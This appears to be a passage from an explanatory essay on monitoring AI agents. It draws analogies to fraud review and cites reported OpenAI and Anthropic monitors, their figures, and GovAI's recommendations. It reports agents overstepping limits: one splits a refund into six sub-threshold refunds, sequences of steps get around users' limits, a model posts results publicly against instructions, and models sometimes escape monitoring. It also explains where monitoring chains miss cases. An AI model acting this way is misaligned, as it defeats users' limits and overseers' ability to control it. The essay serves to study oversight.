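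A reviewer can usually judge a card payment on its own, but an agent's action may make sense only as part of a sequence. Suppose the camera shop lets an agent issue refunds of up to £50 without approval. A customer asks for £270 back, and the agent sends six refunds of £45. Each is below the threshold, like the café owner's cash deposits. The shop could add a daily limit per customer, but somebody would have to think of it in advance. An agent with hundreds of possible actions can also combine them in more ways than a depositor can.

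OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a problem the company found when it let some of its staff use a model built to work alone for very long periods. Steps that each looked acceptable could add up to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company's existing tests had missed such behavior, and it paused access to the model.

OpenAI then built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions so far for signs that the agent is getting around a user's limits. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The test covered only known kinds of failure, and the model did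 not always repeat its earlier behavior.

Judging a sequence as a whole can also reduce false alarms. If a monitor checks each action separately and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of 1,000 harmless actions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, assuming the errors are independent. Users interrupted that often would soon learn to press "continue" out of habit. OpenAI made its first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less, so it faces the same trade-off as a bank that raises its thresholds.

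Some agent actions do harm before anyone can review them. In one evaluation, OpenAI's model posted its results on a public website, although it was told to share them only on an internal channel. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but several people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. Review can prevent such harm only if it happens before the action, as it does when a camera order is held. Capable models have also sometimes escaped monitoring.

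### Reading everything, or adding another level

The best argument for AI reviewers is that they cost little per case. At £3 a check, reviewing a £900 camera order is worthwhile only when the chance of fraud is above one in 300. If a model could do the check for a penny, that threshold would fall to one in 90,000, and the shop could check nearly every camera order. The 20 frauds that its flagging rule misses each month would each get at least one review.

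In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A monitor screened every action before the agent could carry it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. At ten seconds per decision, human reviewers would have needed more than 17,000 full-time staff to do the same screening.

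Software can search old records again once people know what to look for. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts of its models' work and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. No human staff could have searched that many, but the search did not find one January incident until August.

The opposing argument is that someone still has to decide which of the AI reviewer's findings people will see. Besides the monitor that blocks actions, Anthropic has one that examines transcripts afterward. Mint reports that it flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore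 see about one transcript in one or two million, while the camera shop's staff see one order in a hundred. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the 50 were all the serious cases or only as many as the staff had time for, and would have had much the same difficulty with U.S. Bank's capped alerts.

Making review cheaper with AI doesn't solve the problem of a low base rate either. Suppose a model reads the 979,120 payments that the card issuer's rule left unflagged, catches half of the 100 frauds among them, and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the honest ones. It produces 4,945 new alerts, of which about 1 percent are frauds. If people read them all, they have a worse queue than the one they started with. If another model reads the alerts first, it will miss some of the frauds that the first model caught. Suppose the first model catches 90 percent of bad cases, the second passes on 80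 percent of those, and a person recognizes 75 percent of the ones that remain. Together they catch only 54 percent of bad cases.

The two arguments lead to different predictions, which planted cases can test. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, recommends that companies publish the share of their models' output that they monitor, the share of planted attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those that the reviewer escalates, and how long detection takes. Multiplying the second and third figures gives the catch rate of the whole chain. If reading everything improves oversight, that rate should be high even for kinds of misbehavior that the monitor's developers never saw. If it mostly moves the problem up a level, the first monitor may do well while cases are lost between it and the human reviewers.

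Readers can't distinguish the two from the figures that companies now publish. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports of unexpected model behavior and disclosed six, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Such reports are useful but omit any behavior that nobody detected.

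Planted attacks written by people may also be too easy to recognize. To find out whether a worker and its reviewer share mistakes, a company could collect real errors by its agents that were discovered outside the review process, such as through a customer's complaint. It could mix these errors with sound work and have the mixture reviewed by a model from the same family as the worker, a model from a different developer, and a few experienced people with plenty of time. If the people catch many errors that both models clear, adding a third model is unlikely to help much.
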